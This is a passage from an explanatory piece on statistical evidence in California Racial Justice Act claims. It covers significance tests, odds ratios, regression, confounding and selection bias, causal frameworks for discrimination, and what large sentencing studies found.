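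The *Windom* order contains this kind of misreading. The defence's statistician, Richard McCleary, testified that the disparity was 92% likely to be correlated with race, and the prosecution called no statistician to dispute that figure. The judge reasoned that race would still be the likelier explanation even if the remaining 8% probability, assigned to chance, were six times larger. A chi-square test on the same counts gives a statistic of 0.71, with a p-value of about 0.40. Gaps at least that large would be common if race played no part, so the table alone does not support the 92% figure.

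Even when the records cover every case in the county, the test allows for chance by treating the actual decisions as one set of results from a process that could have turned out differently, perhaps with other deputies on duty or other evidence surviving. It also assumes that the decisions are independent. Prosecutors may well treat co-defendants in a gang murder alike, so four people charged together can be closer to one decision than four. Counting them separately makes the p-value smaller than it should be.

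Nor does a low p-value rule out a confounder, such as a difference in gun use between the groups.

### The same rates with half the cases

If the invented county had half as many cases in every cell, the rates and both ratios would stay the same, but the evidence would be weaker:

| | 300 defendants | 150 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Received the enhancement | 120 of 200 Black, 46 of 100 white | 60 of 100 Black, 23 of 50 white |
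| Relative risk | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Odds ratio | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio | 1.08 to 2.86 | 0.89 to 3.49 |
| Chi-square | 5.29 | 2.64 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The 95% confidence interval is the range of odds ratios compatible with the data. To calculate it, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D, and converts the two results back from logarithms. The smallest count contributes most to the width, so adding 1,000 Black defendants to a cohort with only 20 white defendants would not make the result precise. The "95%" means that if the process could be repeated many times and the model were right, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

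An odds ratio of 1 means no disparity. The interval for the smaller county includes 1, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant. This does not show that the county treats the races equally, because the interval also includes an odds ratio of 3, which would be a very large disparity. Having fewer cases makes it harder to tell these possibilities apart.

The interval accounts only for chance. It does not account for other problems, such as that clerks might have recorded many defendants' race wrongly or that the cohort might mix armed and unarmed robbers.

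Many sentencing outcomes, such as sentence length, are quantities. An analyst can turn sentence length into a two-by-two table by counting everyone who received more than, say, ten years, but then a sentence of 121 months counts the same as one of 300. Comparing average sentences preserves these differences in length. Chien and colleagues give the example of an average racial gap of three months, with a 95% interval of one to five months. This kind of result is also easier for a judge to understand than an odds ratio.

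### When the numbers are very small

The chi-square test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable with small counts, so a common rule is to use Fisher's exact test if any expected count is below five. Fisher's test keeps the table's row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of every possible way to fill in the four cells.

Suppose 7 of 8 Black defendants and 2 of 6 white defendants receive an enhancement. Chi-square gives a p-value of 0.04, below the usual 0.05 cut-off. But the expected number of white defendants without the enhancement is only about two, which is too small for chi-square to be reliable. Fisher's exact test considers all 2,002 ways to distribute nine enhancements among 14 people. Of these, 182 produce a split at least as improbable as the actual one, so the p-value is 182 divided by 2,002, or 0.09. A lawyer who used chi-square here would report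 a significant result that Fisher's test does not support.

In *Windom*, McCleary testified that each of the four cells needed at least five people, and the smallest had 18. This minimum is only a check on whether the chi-square approximation works, but the Contra Costa County Superior Court treated it as the number a statistician needs to rule out chance. A difference can be due to chance even when every cell has hundreds of people.

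### Three results from one table

The relative risk, the odds ratio and the chi-square test are all calculated from the same four counts, so when all three show a disparity, they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Both ratios are above 1 when A × D is greater than B × C and below 1 when it is smaller, so they can never show disparities in opposite directions. The chi-square formula uses the same difference, AD − BC, but squares it, so the result doesn't show the direction of the disparity.

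All three methods also test the same hypothesis, that race and the outcome are unrelated. In the 300-person example, the p-value is about 0.02 from chi-square, 0.02 from the odds ratio and 0.03 from the relative risk. They differ slightly because each calculation uses a different approximation. Near the 0.05 cut-off, one method may give a p-value just below it and another just above, without any real conflict in the evidence. Komarla counts eight ways the three methods could agree or diverge. Some of these would be impossible if they referred to the direction of the disparity, and agreement would add almost nothing to the evidence in any case.

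If the analyst used prison records, a similar gap in court records that include people on probation would be partly independent evidence. So would a similar gap in another cohort, such as people charged with the same offence in the same county during different years. To test whether differences in the crimes explain the gap, lawyers who did not know the defendants' race could read the case files and judge which ones justified the enhancement. If prosecutors had alleged it more often against Black defendants even among those cases, that explanation would be less likely.

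Chien and colleagues also recommend checking robustness, or whether a result survives small changes to the sample or comparison. In *Windom*, for example, the prosecution wanted to add two non-Black defendants who had faced the special circumstance until a judge dismissed it. Adding them lowers the odds ratio from 1.44 to 1.32 and the gap from 8.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The direction stays the same, but two people out of 91 account for about a quarter of the gap.

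### Logistic regression

A two-by-two table cannot hold anything else equal. An analyst could split it by prior record, but each further split leaves fewer cases in each part. The usual next step is logistic regression, the form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A simple version for gun enhancements might be:

log(odds of the enhancement) = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × gun fired + b₃ × number of prior prison terms

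"Black" is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and "gun fired" is 1 if a gun was fired and 0 if not. The software finds the values of b that make the actual outcomes most probable. The analyst then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of b₁, which gives the odds ratio for race among defendants with the same values on the other factors.

With race as the only factor, the method gives the same odds ratio as the table. In the 300-person example, b₁ is 0.566 and the odds ratio is 1.76. If adding the gun and prior terms reduced b₁ to 0.20, the odds ratio would fall to 1.22. This would suggest that those factors account for much of the original gap, but race could still influence the factors themselves.

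Adjusted odds ratios are hard to compare with raw ones because adding a factor that strongly affects the outcome can move the odds ratio for race further from 1, even if the factor is unrelated to race. An analyst can avoid this problem by using the fitted model to predict each person's chance of the enhancement twice, once with race set to Black and once with it set to white, and averaging the differences. The result is a gap in percentage points, which a lawyer is also less likely to misreport than an odds ratio.

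A rough and disputed rule for regression is to have at least ten people with the rarer result for each factor in the model. In *Windom*, 37 defendants did not face the special circumstance, so the rule would allow about three factors, including race. Komarla mentions logistic regression as a possible addition to Redo.io's three measures. It would be more useful than another measure from the same table because it uses information that isn't in the table, but it wouldn't correct any errors in the records.

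### Statistical significance and a "significant difference"

The Act makes statistical significance optional, so its "significant difference" must mean something else. Chien and colleagues found no standard meaning for the phrase elsewhere in law or statistics, although another California statute defines a significant difference in a child's development as a 25% delay. The state Supreme Court issued four rulings on the Act in June 2026, but the claims that *Justices clarify and narrow path for Racial Justice Act claims* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes were about courtroom language.

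Chien and colleagues argue that the conventional significance cut-off of 0.05 is too strict for these claims. It reduces false positives (findings of a disparity where none exists) but increases false negatives (missed disparities). They think the legislature was more concerned about false negatives, citing statements such as its aim that race should play "no role at all" in convictions and sentences. They also point out that a defendant only has to meet a "fifty percent plus a feather" standard to prove a violation.

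The point about priorities is persuasive, but nobody can convert the "more likely than not" standard into a p-value. In a county with no disparity, p-values fall below 0.5 about half the time. If judges accepted such results as meeting the standard, they would find disparities in many fair counties.

Washington's Supreme Court faced a similar question in *State v. Gregory* (2018), a death penalty case in which the p-value was 0.11. The court described this as at most an 11% chance. Chien and colleagues use the case to show that legal standards can differ from scientific ones, but caution that the court's description would hold only if the analysis included every relevant variable. Even then, 0.11 would not be the probability that chance explained the result.

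The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement gives judges good reason not to treat 0.05 as the line between proof and no proof. In it, Wasserstein and Lazar warn against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They add that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that one near 0.05 is only weak evidence by itself. A later editorial in the association's journal recommended dropping the term "statistically significant".

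A task force convened by the association's president in 2019 disagreed with abandoning the tests. In its statement, reprinted in Amstat News as *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, it defends p-values as useful when properly applied and interpreted. It also accepts that thresholds can help when someone has to act, provided they reflect the consequences of a wrong decision. This fits a judge's position better than a ban does, since a judge must grant or deny the motion. It also fits the Act's lower standard for discovery, where a mistake only creates some work for the county.

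Komarla and Chien and colleagues both ask whether a small but precisely measured disparity should matter more than a larger, less certain one. Consider two invented counties, assuming for simplicity that no confounder affects either:

| | Large county | Small county |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 10,000 Black, 10,000 white | 100 Black, 50 white |
| Enhancement rates | 52% and 50% | 60% and 46% |
| Gap, with 95% interval | 2 points (0.6 to 3.4) | 14 points (−3 to 31) |
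| p-value | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Extra enhancements for Black defendants | 200 of 5,200 | 14 of 60 |

The last row shows how many fewer enhancements Black defendants would have received if they had gotten them at the same rate as white defendants. A judge who relied on p-values would act only in the large county. The disparity there affects more people in total, but only about 4% of the Black defendants who received the enhancement would have avoided it at the white rate. In the small county, the best estimate is 23%, although the true gap could be zero.

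Chien and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between such cases. They recommend starting with the confidence interval for the difference, which at least shows the judge both the size of the disparity and its uncertainty. For a defendant in the small county, the interval is a better summary than "not significant" because it shows that the data are compatible with both no disparity and a very large one.

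## Choosing which differences between defendants to hold equal

In the invented county of 300 defendants, 60% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants received the enhancement. Suppose the analyst now separates the defendants by whether prosecutors alleged a strike:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Strike alleged | 105 of 150 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| No strike alleged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
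| All defendants | 120 of 200 (60%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

The 14-percentage-point gap disappears within each row. The overall rates differ only because 75% of the Black defendants had a strike, compared with 40% of the white defendants. If strikes simply reflect past convictions, criminal record is a confounder and the prosecutors treated similar defendants alike.

But a strike counts only if a prosecutor alleges it. Suppose that 80% of each group (160 Black and 80 white defendants) had a past conviction that qualified as a strike. Prosecutors alleged it against 150 of the 160 Black defendants but only 40 of the 80 white ones. People without an alleged strike still received the enhancement 30% of the time. Every number in the table above stays the same, but grouping people by their actual convictions gives a different answer:

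| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying conviction | 108 of 160 (67.5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| No qualifying conviction | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Among people with similar records, Black defendants now fare much worse. Equal shares of the two groups have qualifying convictions, so holding convictions equal leaves the whole 14-point gap in place. Controlling for the alleged strike, a downstream variable, hid the discrimination. An analyst could not discover this from the first table without also knowing about the convictions that prosecutors chose not to use.

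### Controlling for too little or too much

Omitted-variable bias is the error caused by leaving out a confounder. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that considers applicants' payment history. If payment history differs by race and the researcher has no record of it, the bank may appear to discriminate when it doesn't.

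Sentencing researchers have traditionally controlled for as many legal factors as possible. *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, by Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, describes a growing objection that judges and prosecutors decide many of those factors themselves. For example, a judge who reduces a sentence for remorse must first decide whether the remorse is genuine. If judges more readily believe white defendants, a regression that controls for remorse will remove part of the bias it is supposed to measure. The resulting error is called post-treatment bias. Leaving remorse out can also distort the estimate, because one group may in fact express it more often.

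Controlling for a variable can also hide unfairness in a rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers, and the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Jung and colleagues explain that a regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap because it held equal the requirement in dispute. They call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Their other example is redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

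### Drawing the causes

Pina-Sánchez and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which controls create which bias. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first affects the second. Three arrangements matter most:

- **A chain**, such as race → alleged strike → sentence. Controlling for the strike blocks this route, so the estimate leaves out any harm that race caused through it.
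- **A fork**, in which one factor, a confounder, affects two others. Controlling for it removes the association that it creates between them.
- **A collider**, in which two factors affect a third. Controlling for the third factor, or studying only people who share it, can create an association between the other two that did not exist before.

A diagram would be useful in court because the two sides' experts could use it to identify the arrow they disagree about, though it is not evidence that its arrows are right.

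The team recommends always controlling for facts settled before the decision-maker saw the case, such as the type of drug, and running the analysis both with and without those the decision-maker helped to determine. Which facts belong in each group depends on whose decisions the analyst is studying. A charge is a settled fact for a study of judges, but not for one that includes prosecutors. Most cases end in plea bargains, so a study of sentences usually has to include prosecutors.

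Pina-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on 72,943 federal drug-trafficking sentences from 2020 to 2023. They identified five controls that could go either way: the court district, the final offence level, the final criminal history category, detention before trial, and a reduction for helping the prosecution. They then ran the analysis with each of the 31 possible combinations:

| Compared with white defendants | Black defendants | Hispanic defendants |
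|---|---|---|
| None of the five controls | 9% longer | 11% shorter |
| All five controls | 6% longer | 5% longer |
| Middle 95% of the 31 results | 4% to 12% longer | 18% shorter to 18% longer |

For Hispanic defendants, the result depends on the choice of controls, so Pina-Sánchez and colleagues draw no conclusion. The result for Black defendants is much more stable, but it could still be wrong if all 31 versions share a flaw. For example, none of them included drug quantity as a separate factor.

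### People missing from the data

Selection bias arises when the process that puts people into a dataset is related to both race and the outcome. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people commit robberies, and half of the robberies in each group are serious. Judges give everyone who committed a serious robbery 60 months in prison. They imprison some of the people who committed minor robberies for 24 months and give the rest probation:

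| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Serious robberies leading to prison | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Minor robberies leading to prison | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average term among prisoners | 44 months | 54 months |
| Average for everyone, with probation as zero | 39.6 months | 32.4 months |

Judges were much harsher to Black people who committed minor robberies, but an analyst who saw only the prisoners would conclude that white people received longer sentences. Prison is a collider here because race and the seriousness of the crime both affect who goes to prison. People who committed minor robberies make up 44% of the Black prisoners and only 17% of the white ones, which lowers the average sentence for Black prisoners.

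Controlling for seriousness would not reveal the discrimination. In the prison data, every serious robbery led to 60 months and every minor one to 24, so robberies of equal seriousness would show no gap. This is a serious problem for a prison-only dataset such as Redo.io's. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues included federal probation sentences by counting them as zero months.

### What it means for race to be a cause

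*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a common view that a person is discriminated against only if she is treated worse than others because of her race. The causal part of this view is difficult because researchers can't change a defendant's race and run the case again, the way they can give a patient a drug or withhold it.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, make the question manageable by asking about one decision-maker at one stage. A prosecutor reads a police report about someone who has been arrested and decides whether to file charges. Imagine an experiment that changes only the race stated in the report. The effect of race is then:

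average of [Y(Black) − Y(white)] among arrested people

Y(Black) is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person when the report describes them as Black, and 0 otherwise. Y(white) is the same for a report that describes them as white. The prosecutor sees only one version of each report, so the analyst has to estimate the difference by comparing different people. Gaebler and colleagues show that this works under two conditions:

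- **Subset ignorability:** among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race that the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would respond to either version of the report. This fails if, say, prosecutors saw witness statements that the analyst did not, and such statements were more common in white defendants' cases.
- **Overlap:** every kind of case includes people of both races, so that everyone has a counterpart, as in matching.

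The analyst groups similar cases, finds the racial gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all cases. For the invented county, grouping by alleged strikes gives an average gap of zero. Grouping by qualifying convictions gives 80% of 17.5 points plus 20% of zero, or 14 points.

The framework also determines which grouping to use, because it requires control variables to be fixed before the decision-maker perceives the person's race. A study of these prosecutors should therefore control for past convictions, which were already fixed by then, and leave out strike allegations, which the prosecutors made themselves after reading the file.

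The same attention to timing answers a warning from Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo that a study of arrested people can give misleading results if police discriminate in whom they arrest. Gaebler and colleagues reply that the arrest comes before the prosecutor's decision, so researchers can measure bias by prosecutors even if the police were biased. In simulations where police and prosecutors both discriminated, the researchers' estimates were accurate when based on everything the prosecutors saw. When the researchers left out the police reports, they underestimated the prosecutors' discrimination, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

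They then studied 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After the team adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offences, the location, weapons and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 higher. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of perceived race on whether these prosecutors filed charges. The estimate does not measure whether they filed more serious charges against Black people, which is what a charging claim under the Racial Justice Act concerns.

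Gaebler and colleagues' question is also narrower than the Act's because they deliberately set aside any discrimination that shaped the police report or the person's criminal history. The Act rejects race-neutral reasons that such discrimination influenced, so a finding that prosecutors were unbiased would not necessarily defeat a claim. Among 1,637 drug-possession cases in the same data, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, but 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say this could be an unjustified burden even if no prosecutor was biased.

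Some critics reject the imagined experiment altogether. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that researchers cannot isolate race, because what it means to be Black in the United States includes where people live and how police treat them. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts much of this view but argues that it is compatible with causal statistics. A study could compare Black and white people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. It could also compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a white person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt argues that both comparisons can measure an effect of race on a prosecutor, and that researchers have to choose between them based on the question they are asking.

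The choice can matter a great deal, as Leavitt shows by reanalysing an experiment on Spanish-language political campaigning. Hispanic voters showed no measurable preference for Hispanic candidates when other traits were held equal, but did when those traits varied as they usually do with ethnicity. In the invented county, the corresponding effects are zero with strikes held equal and 14 points with each group's usual share of strikes. A prosecutor who considered only strikes, not race, would still produce the 14-point effect. A defendant under the Act therefore can't just choose the broader comparison. The other people must be "similarly situated", so a judge has to decide which traits may vary.

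### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Analysts never have every relevant factor, so they use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a missing one would have to be to erase the gap. One simple measure is the E-value, which Pina-Sánchez and colleagues recommend for ratios of rates:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

RR is the relative risk, which is 1.30 in the invented county, so E is about 1.9. A missing factor could explain the whole gap if it were 1.9 times as common among Black defendants and made the enhancement 1.9 times as likely. A factor with a weaker link to race would need a stronger link to the enhancement, and vice versa. The alleged strikes are strong enough to explain the gap, since they were 1.9 times as common among Black defendants, and people with one received the enhancement 2.3 times as often.

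The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. Here that end is 1.03, which gives an E-value of only about 1.2. A fairly weak missing factor could therefore make the data compatible with no disparity.

It is hard to know whether an unrecorded factor is distorting a result, but researchers can compare its possible effect with those of the recorded factors. Gaebler and colleagues knew that they lacked some information, such as forensic evidence. They calculated that a missing factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the direction of the small racial gap they found, but one as informative as the alleged offences could. In an extreme case, a missing factor as informative as everything they had recorded except the alleged offences could have hidden an effect of more than 13 percentage points. They considered their result moderately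 robust, which seems reasonable for the finding of no large effect, but not for the exact figure.

For the federal drug sentences, Pina-Sánchez and colleagues used a related measure, the robustness value. The gap for Black defendants could disappear if a missing factor explained between 2.3% and 4.1% of the remaining variation in both race and sentence length, depending on the controls. Drug quantity could easily explain that much of the variation in sentences. They doubt that it differs enough by race to close the gap, but they cite figures from 2001 to 2003, which are weak support for a claim about sentences imposed two decades later.

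Sensitivity analysis addresses factors that were left out. It does not detect when an analyst has controlled for something that should have been left out, such as an alleged strike.

### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues developed risk-adjusted regression to avoid controlling for too much. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they suspect of carrying a weapon, so the legitimate aim is to find weapons. The method has three steps:

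1. Use all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon.
2. Compare how often police frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance.
3. Test whether a missing factor could explain the result.

A detail such as a "furtive movement" therefore counts only to the extent that it helps to predict a weapon. In an ordinary regression, it would count to the extent that officers reacted to it, even if they were wrong to do so. The difference was large:

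| What the analysis held equal | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | About 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

The risk-adjusted gap was larger than the raw one because an estimated 2.7% of the white people whom police stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. When Jung and colleagues also controlled for location, the ratio stayed at about 2 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people. The gaps also remained when they assumed that an unmeasured factor tripled both the odds of being frisked and the odds of carrying a weapon.

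The method requires a decision with a measurable aim, such as finding weapons in a frisk. A prison sentence has several aims, including punishment in proportion to the crime, and no later event shows whether a punishment was proportionate. An analyst could use the risk of reoffending instead, but would usually have to measure it by new arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. The method suits bail decisions better because courts record whether people return for their hearings.

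A simpler idea from Ayres may be more useful for sentencing. The analyst includes a disputed factor but caps how much it can explain at a justifiable amount. For example, if the law adds five years for a certain prior conviction, the analyst could let that conviction account for at most five years of the sentence. Jung and colleagues caution that such limits are hard to determine and defend.

### The dispute over criminal history

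Criminal history is the most important control in many of these cases. In *A theoretical and empirical critique of racial innocence in sentencing*, Omori, Early and Torres (2025) examined how much controlling for it, along with other choices, affected the results for 86,340 felony arrests in Miami-Dade County, Florida, between 2012 and 2015. They began with a conventional model of people convicted of felonies, holding criminal history, charge severity and other factors equal. It predicted a 24.4% chance of incarceration for Black people and a 21.1% chance for white people.

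When they then gave each group its own average characteristics in the same model, the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to more than 6. This was partly because 64.5% of the Black people in the data had a prior felony arrest, compared with 51.9% of the white people. When they started from everyone arrested and accounted for who was later convicted, the predicted rates were 24.9% for Black people and 18.4% for white people.

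Omori and colleagues argue that conventional studies make racial inequality look smaller by treating such differences as neutral. Their figures show how much of the inequality a conventional control removes, but not how much of it is discrimination, because the second calculation would have given the same result if the difference in records came entirely from differences in behaviour. The larger gap among arrested people, 6.5 percentage points, needs similar caution. The effect of race itself in that model was only about one point, so most of the gap probably came from other differences between the groups. Arrested Black people were also less likely to be convicted than arrested white people with similar recorded characteristics. Prosecutors may have been lenient, or police may have arrested Black people on weaker evidence.

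The argument for controlling for criminal history is strong. Someone who commits a robbery after serving a prison term for another has done something a first-time robber has not, and the law requires judges to treat them differently. If an analyst ignored records, any county where records differed by race would appear to discriminate, even if its prosecutors and judges treated everyone with the same record identically. Biased policing also does not mean that a convicted person was innocent of the earlier crime.

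The argument against holding criminal records equal is that a record depends on policing as well as behaviour. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people each commit one crime, but police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and catch 200 of the Black people and 100 of the white people. Later, all 2,000 commit a robbery and are caught. If a robbery leads to three years in prison and a record adds two more, the average sentence is 3.4 years for the Black group and 3.2 for the white group. An analyst who controls for records will find no gap, although the two groups behaved identically. An analyst looking for biased judges would find none either, because every judge applied the same rule equally.

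Both arguments are sound, and how much weight each deserves depends on the kind of record. Omori and colleagues' measure of criminal history includes prior felony arrests, even those that did not lead to a conviction. Treating such an arrest as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence is hard to justify. A past conviction for armed robbery is different because victims usually report robberies, so police can learn of one without patrolling nearby. A conviction for drug possession depends much more on whom police choose to search. An analyst could therefore control for these types of conviction separately instead of combining them into one score.

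Komarla lets Redo.io's users choose which differences between defendants to hold equal. A careful lawyer would run the comparison with and without controls for criminal history and disclose both results. If the racial gap remains when criminal records are held equal, the dispute over criminal history matters much less to the case. If the gap disappears, the lawyer needs evidence about how defendants came to have those records, such as local arrest patterns or qualifying convictions that prosecutors did not allege as strikes, but Redo.io's prison tables can't provide either.

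## What large studies found, and how results moved with method and sample

Chien and colleagues applied both of their definitions of similar conduct to the California justice department's records for 2010 to 2021.

### Felony or misdemeanour

Wobblers, crimes that prosecutors may charge as either a felony or a misdemeanour, account for just under a third of the Penal Code cases in the records. Prosecutors charged about 36% of these cases as misdemeanours. For the five most common wobblers among men, the team divided the felony charging rate for Black or Hispanic defendants by the rate for white defendants. It calculated this ratio for all men, men with a prior felony conviction, men without one, and men with no earlier arrest in the records.

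In Los Angeles County, Black men's felony charging rates were mostly 10% to 30% higher than white men's. The gaps remained among first-time offenders, and some were larger. Hispanic men's rates were close to white men's. For the three most common wobblers (offenses that can be charged as felonies or misdemeanors), the gap between Black and white men was about as large in felony convictions as in felony charging, but for assault with a deadly weapon and for vandalism it had disappeared by conviction.

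Other differences between the cases could still explain the gap among first-time offenders. The records omit juvenile cases and cases from other states, so some people counted as first-time offenders had prior cases. They also don't record whether someone had a weapon, which is a legitimate reason to charge a felony. And because each row in the data is one count, a person facing three counts appears three times, which can make the results look more precise than they are.

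Results also varied by county. This table covers men with no prior felony conviction:

| Wobbler | Counties where Black men's felony rate exceeded white men's | Counties where Hispanic men's did |
|---|---|---|
| Injuring a spouse or partner | 63% | 63% |
| Receiving stolen property | 69% | 60% |
| Assault with a deadly weapon other than a gun | 76% | 84% |
| Vandalism | 35% | 57% |
| Second-degree burglary | 74% | 71% |

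If race made no difference, chance would put roughly half the counties on each side of parity. The pattern for most of these crimes therefore suggests that race made a difference, although the pattern for Black men is reversed for vandalism. Hispanic men faced felony assault charges more often than white men in most counties but at nearly the same rate in Los Angeles, so a lawyer can't assume that a finding from Los Angeles holds elsewhere.

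Small counties may have too few Black residents or defendants for a comparison. Sierra and Alpine counties together had an estimated 13 Black residents. In Modoc County, fewer than ten Black people had any felony conviction during the whole period. Even for the most common wobbler, Chien and colleagues could not calculate a relative risk in some counties, and in others the confidence interval extended past both ends of their chart.

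### Pimping, pandering and trafficking

Chien and colleagues' second case study compares six of these overlapping offences, whose penalties range from six months in jail to life in prison. If prosecutors chose harsher charges for Black defendants, Black people should be most over-represented among the most serious charges.

Chien and colleagues found that prosecutors in Los Angeles County charged Black people with six offences at 38 to 270 times the per-capita rate for white people. In Santa Clara County, the range was 144 to 386 times. But the ratios did not rise with the severity of the charge, so the researchers found no consistent sign that prosecutors were choosing harsher charges for Black defendants.

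The highest ratios are also the least reliable. The figure of 270 concerns pimping a child under 16, and the published rates imply that it rests on 84 charges against Black defendants and just one against a white defendant. A second white charge would have halved it. The three offences with the most cases in Los Angeles give a much steadier picture:

| Offence, Los Angeles County | Charges against Black defendants | Charges against white defendants | Ratio of population rates |
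|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising or profiting from prostitution (misdemeanour) | 787 | 66 | 38 |
| Pimping (felony) | 502 | 42 | 38 |
| Pandering (felony) | 404 | 32 | 41 |

The misdemeanour made up 46% of these charges for Black defendants and 47% for white defendants, so a lawyer could use the same table to report a 38-fold disparity or almost none. The 38-fold figure compares everyone in the county and includes the effects of whatever led police to make arrests. The comparison of charges covers only people whom prosecutors had already charged, so it would miss any bias in deciding whom to arrest or charge at all. Chien and colleagues think the 38-fold figure might still be the kind of evidence the Act was meant to address, and that discovery could help explain it. For a charging claim, the comparison among people already charged is closer to what the defendant has to prove.

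Across all crimes, Black Californians had about three times as many incidents involving an arrest per capita as white Californians. Among cases that reached a court outcome, conviction rates were almost equal, at 74.6% and 74.8%. Among people convicted, 11.1% of Black defendants and 5.6% of white defendants went to prison. Chien and colleagues attribute this difference to Black defendants' more serious charges and longer records.

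### Federal sentences with and without probation

Federal records have more detail about each crime and cover far more cases than any California county. Federal judges use sentencing guidelines, in which points for the crime and for the defendant's record lead to a recommended range of months. The agency that writes the guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), studied sentences from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, controlling for the available personal and offence characteristics. Its sample included more than 300,000 people, of whom 94% went to prison. Leaving out the other 6% changed the results dramatically:

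| Comparison | All sentences | Prison sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Black men with white men | 13.4% longer | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men with white men | 11.2% longer | 1.9% longer |
| Hispanic women with white women | 27.8% longer | 5.9% shorter |

Most of the gap among men came from the decision whether to imprison someone at all. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get probation, and Hispanic men were 26.6% less likely.

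A small group can have this much influence partly because analysts usually calculate percentage gaps from the logarithm of sentence length. Zero has no logarithm, so they have to assign probation an artificial length. The Commission's earlier work used 0.01 months, a choice that *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) calls arbitrary. Suppose everyone who goes to prison gets exactly 40 months, and 8% of white defendants and 6% of Black defendants get probation. If probation counts as 0.01 months, Black defendants' sentences come out 18% longer. If it counts as one month, the gap is 8%. A plain average, with probation as zero, gives 2%.

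The Commission refined its methods for the 2023 report, but any single percentage covering both prison and probation still needs some conversion of this kind. Reporting the choice between prison and probation separately from the length of prison terms is clearer. The prison-only figure can't replace the overall one, because leaving out probation can cause selection bias.

The Commission also divided prisoners by the length of their terms. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer than white men's among those serving up to 18 months, 1.3% longer among those serving 18 to 60 months, and about 1% shorter among those serving more than 60 months. Sorting people by their sentences hides some of the disparity, so these figures don't show that judges treat serious cases more evenly. If bias raises a Black man's sentence from 17 months to 20, he moves into the middle group, where his term is among the shortest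 and lowers the Black average.

### Whether the gap grew after 2005

The guidelines were binding until *United States v. Booker* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court made them advisory. The Court gave judges still more freedom in *Gall v. United States* (2007). Whether racial gaps then grew became an important question for Congress, because the Commission was asking it to restore much of the guidelines' force. The Commission's researchers, Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013), in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*, give these figures for Black men compared with white men:

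| Period | Judges' freedom to depart from the guidelines | Black men's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 to April 2003 | Some | 11.2% longer |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | Very little | 5.5% longer |
| January 2005 to December 2007 | Guidelines advisory | 15.2% longer |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | Wider still | 19.5% longer |

The gap more than tripled if one starts in 2003, but it less than doubled if one starts in 1998.

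*Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* (Ulmer, Light and Kramer, 2011) repeated an earlier version of the Commission's analysis and then changed some of its assumptions. It found that gaps in sentence length after 2005 were generally comparable with those before 2003, and that immigration cases accounted for a significant part of the gap for Black men. Defendants' criminal records also affected sentences beyond their effect on the guideline range, and accounted for a notable part of the disparity. But Black men's odds of going to prison at all rose significantly after *Gall*.

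The two studies agreed more than their main findings suggest. Scott (2011), in *Race disparity under advisory guidelines*, points out that both found a persistent and growing racial gap in who was sentenced to prison rather than probation. Both also found that the disparity for Black men was smallest in 2003 and 2004, when judges had the least sentencing discretion.

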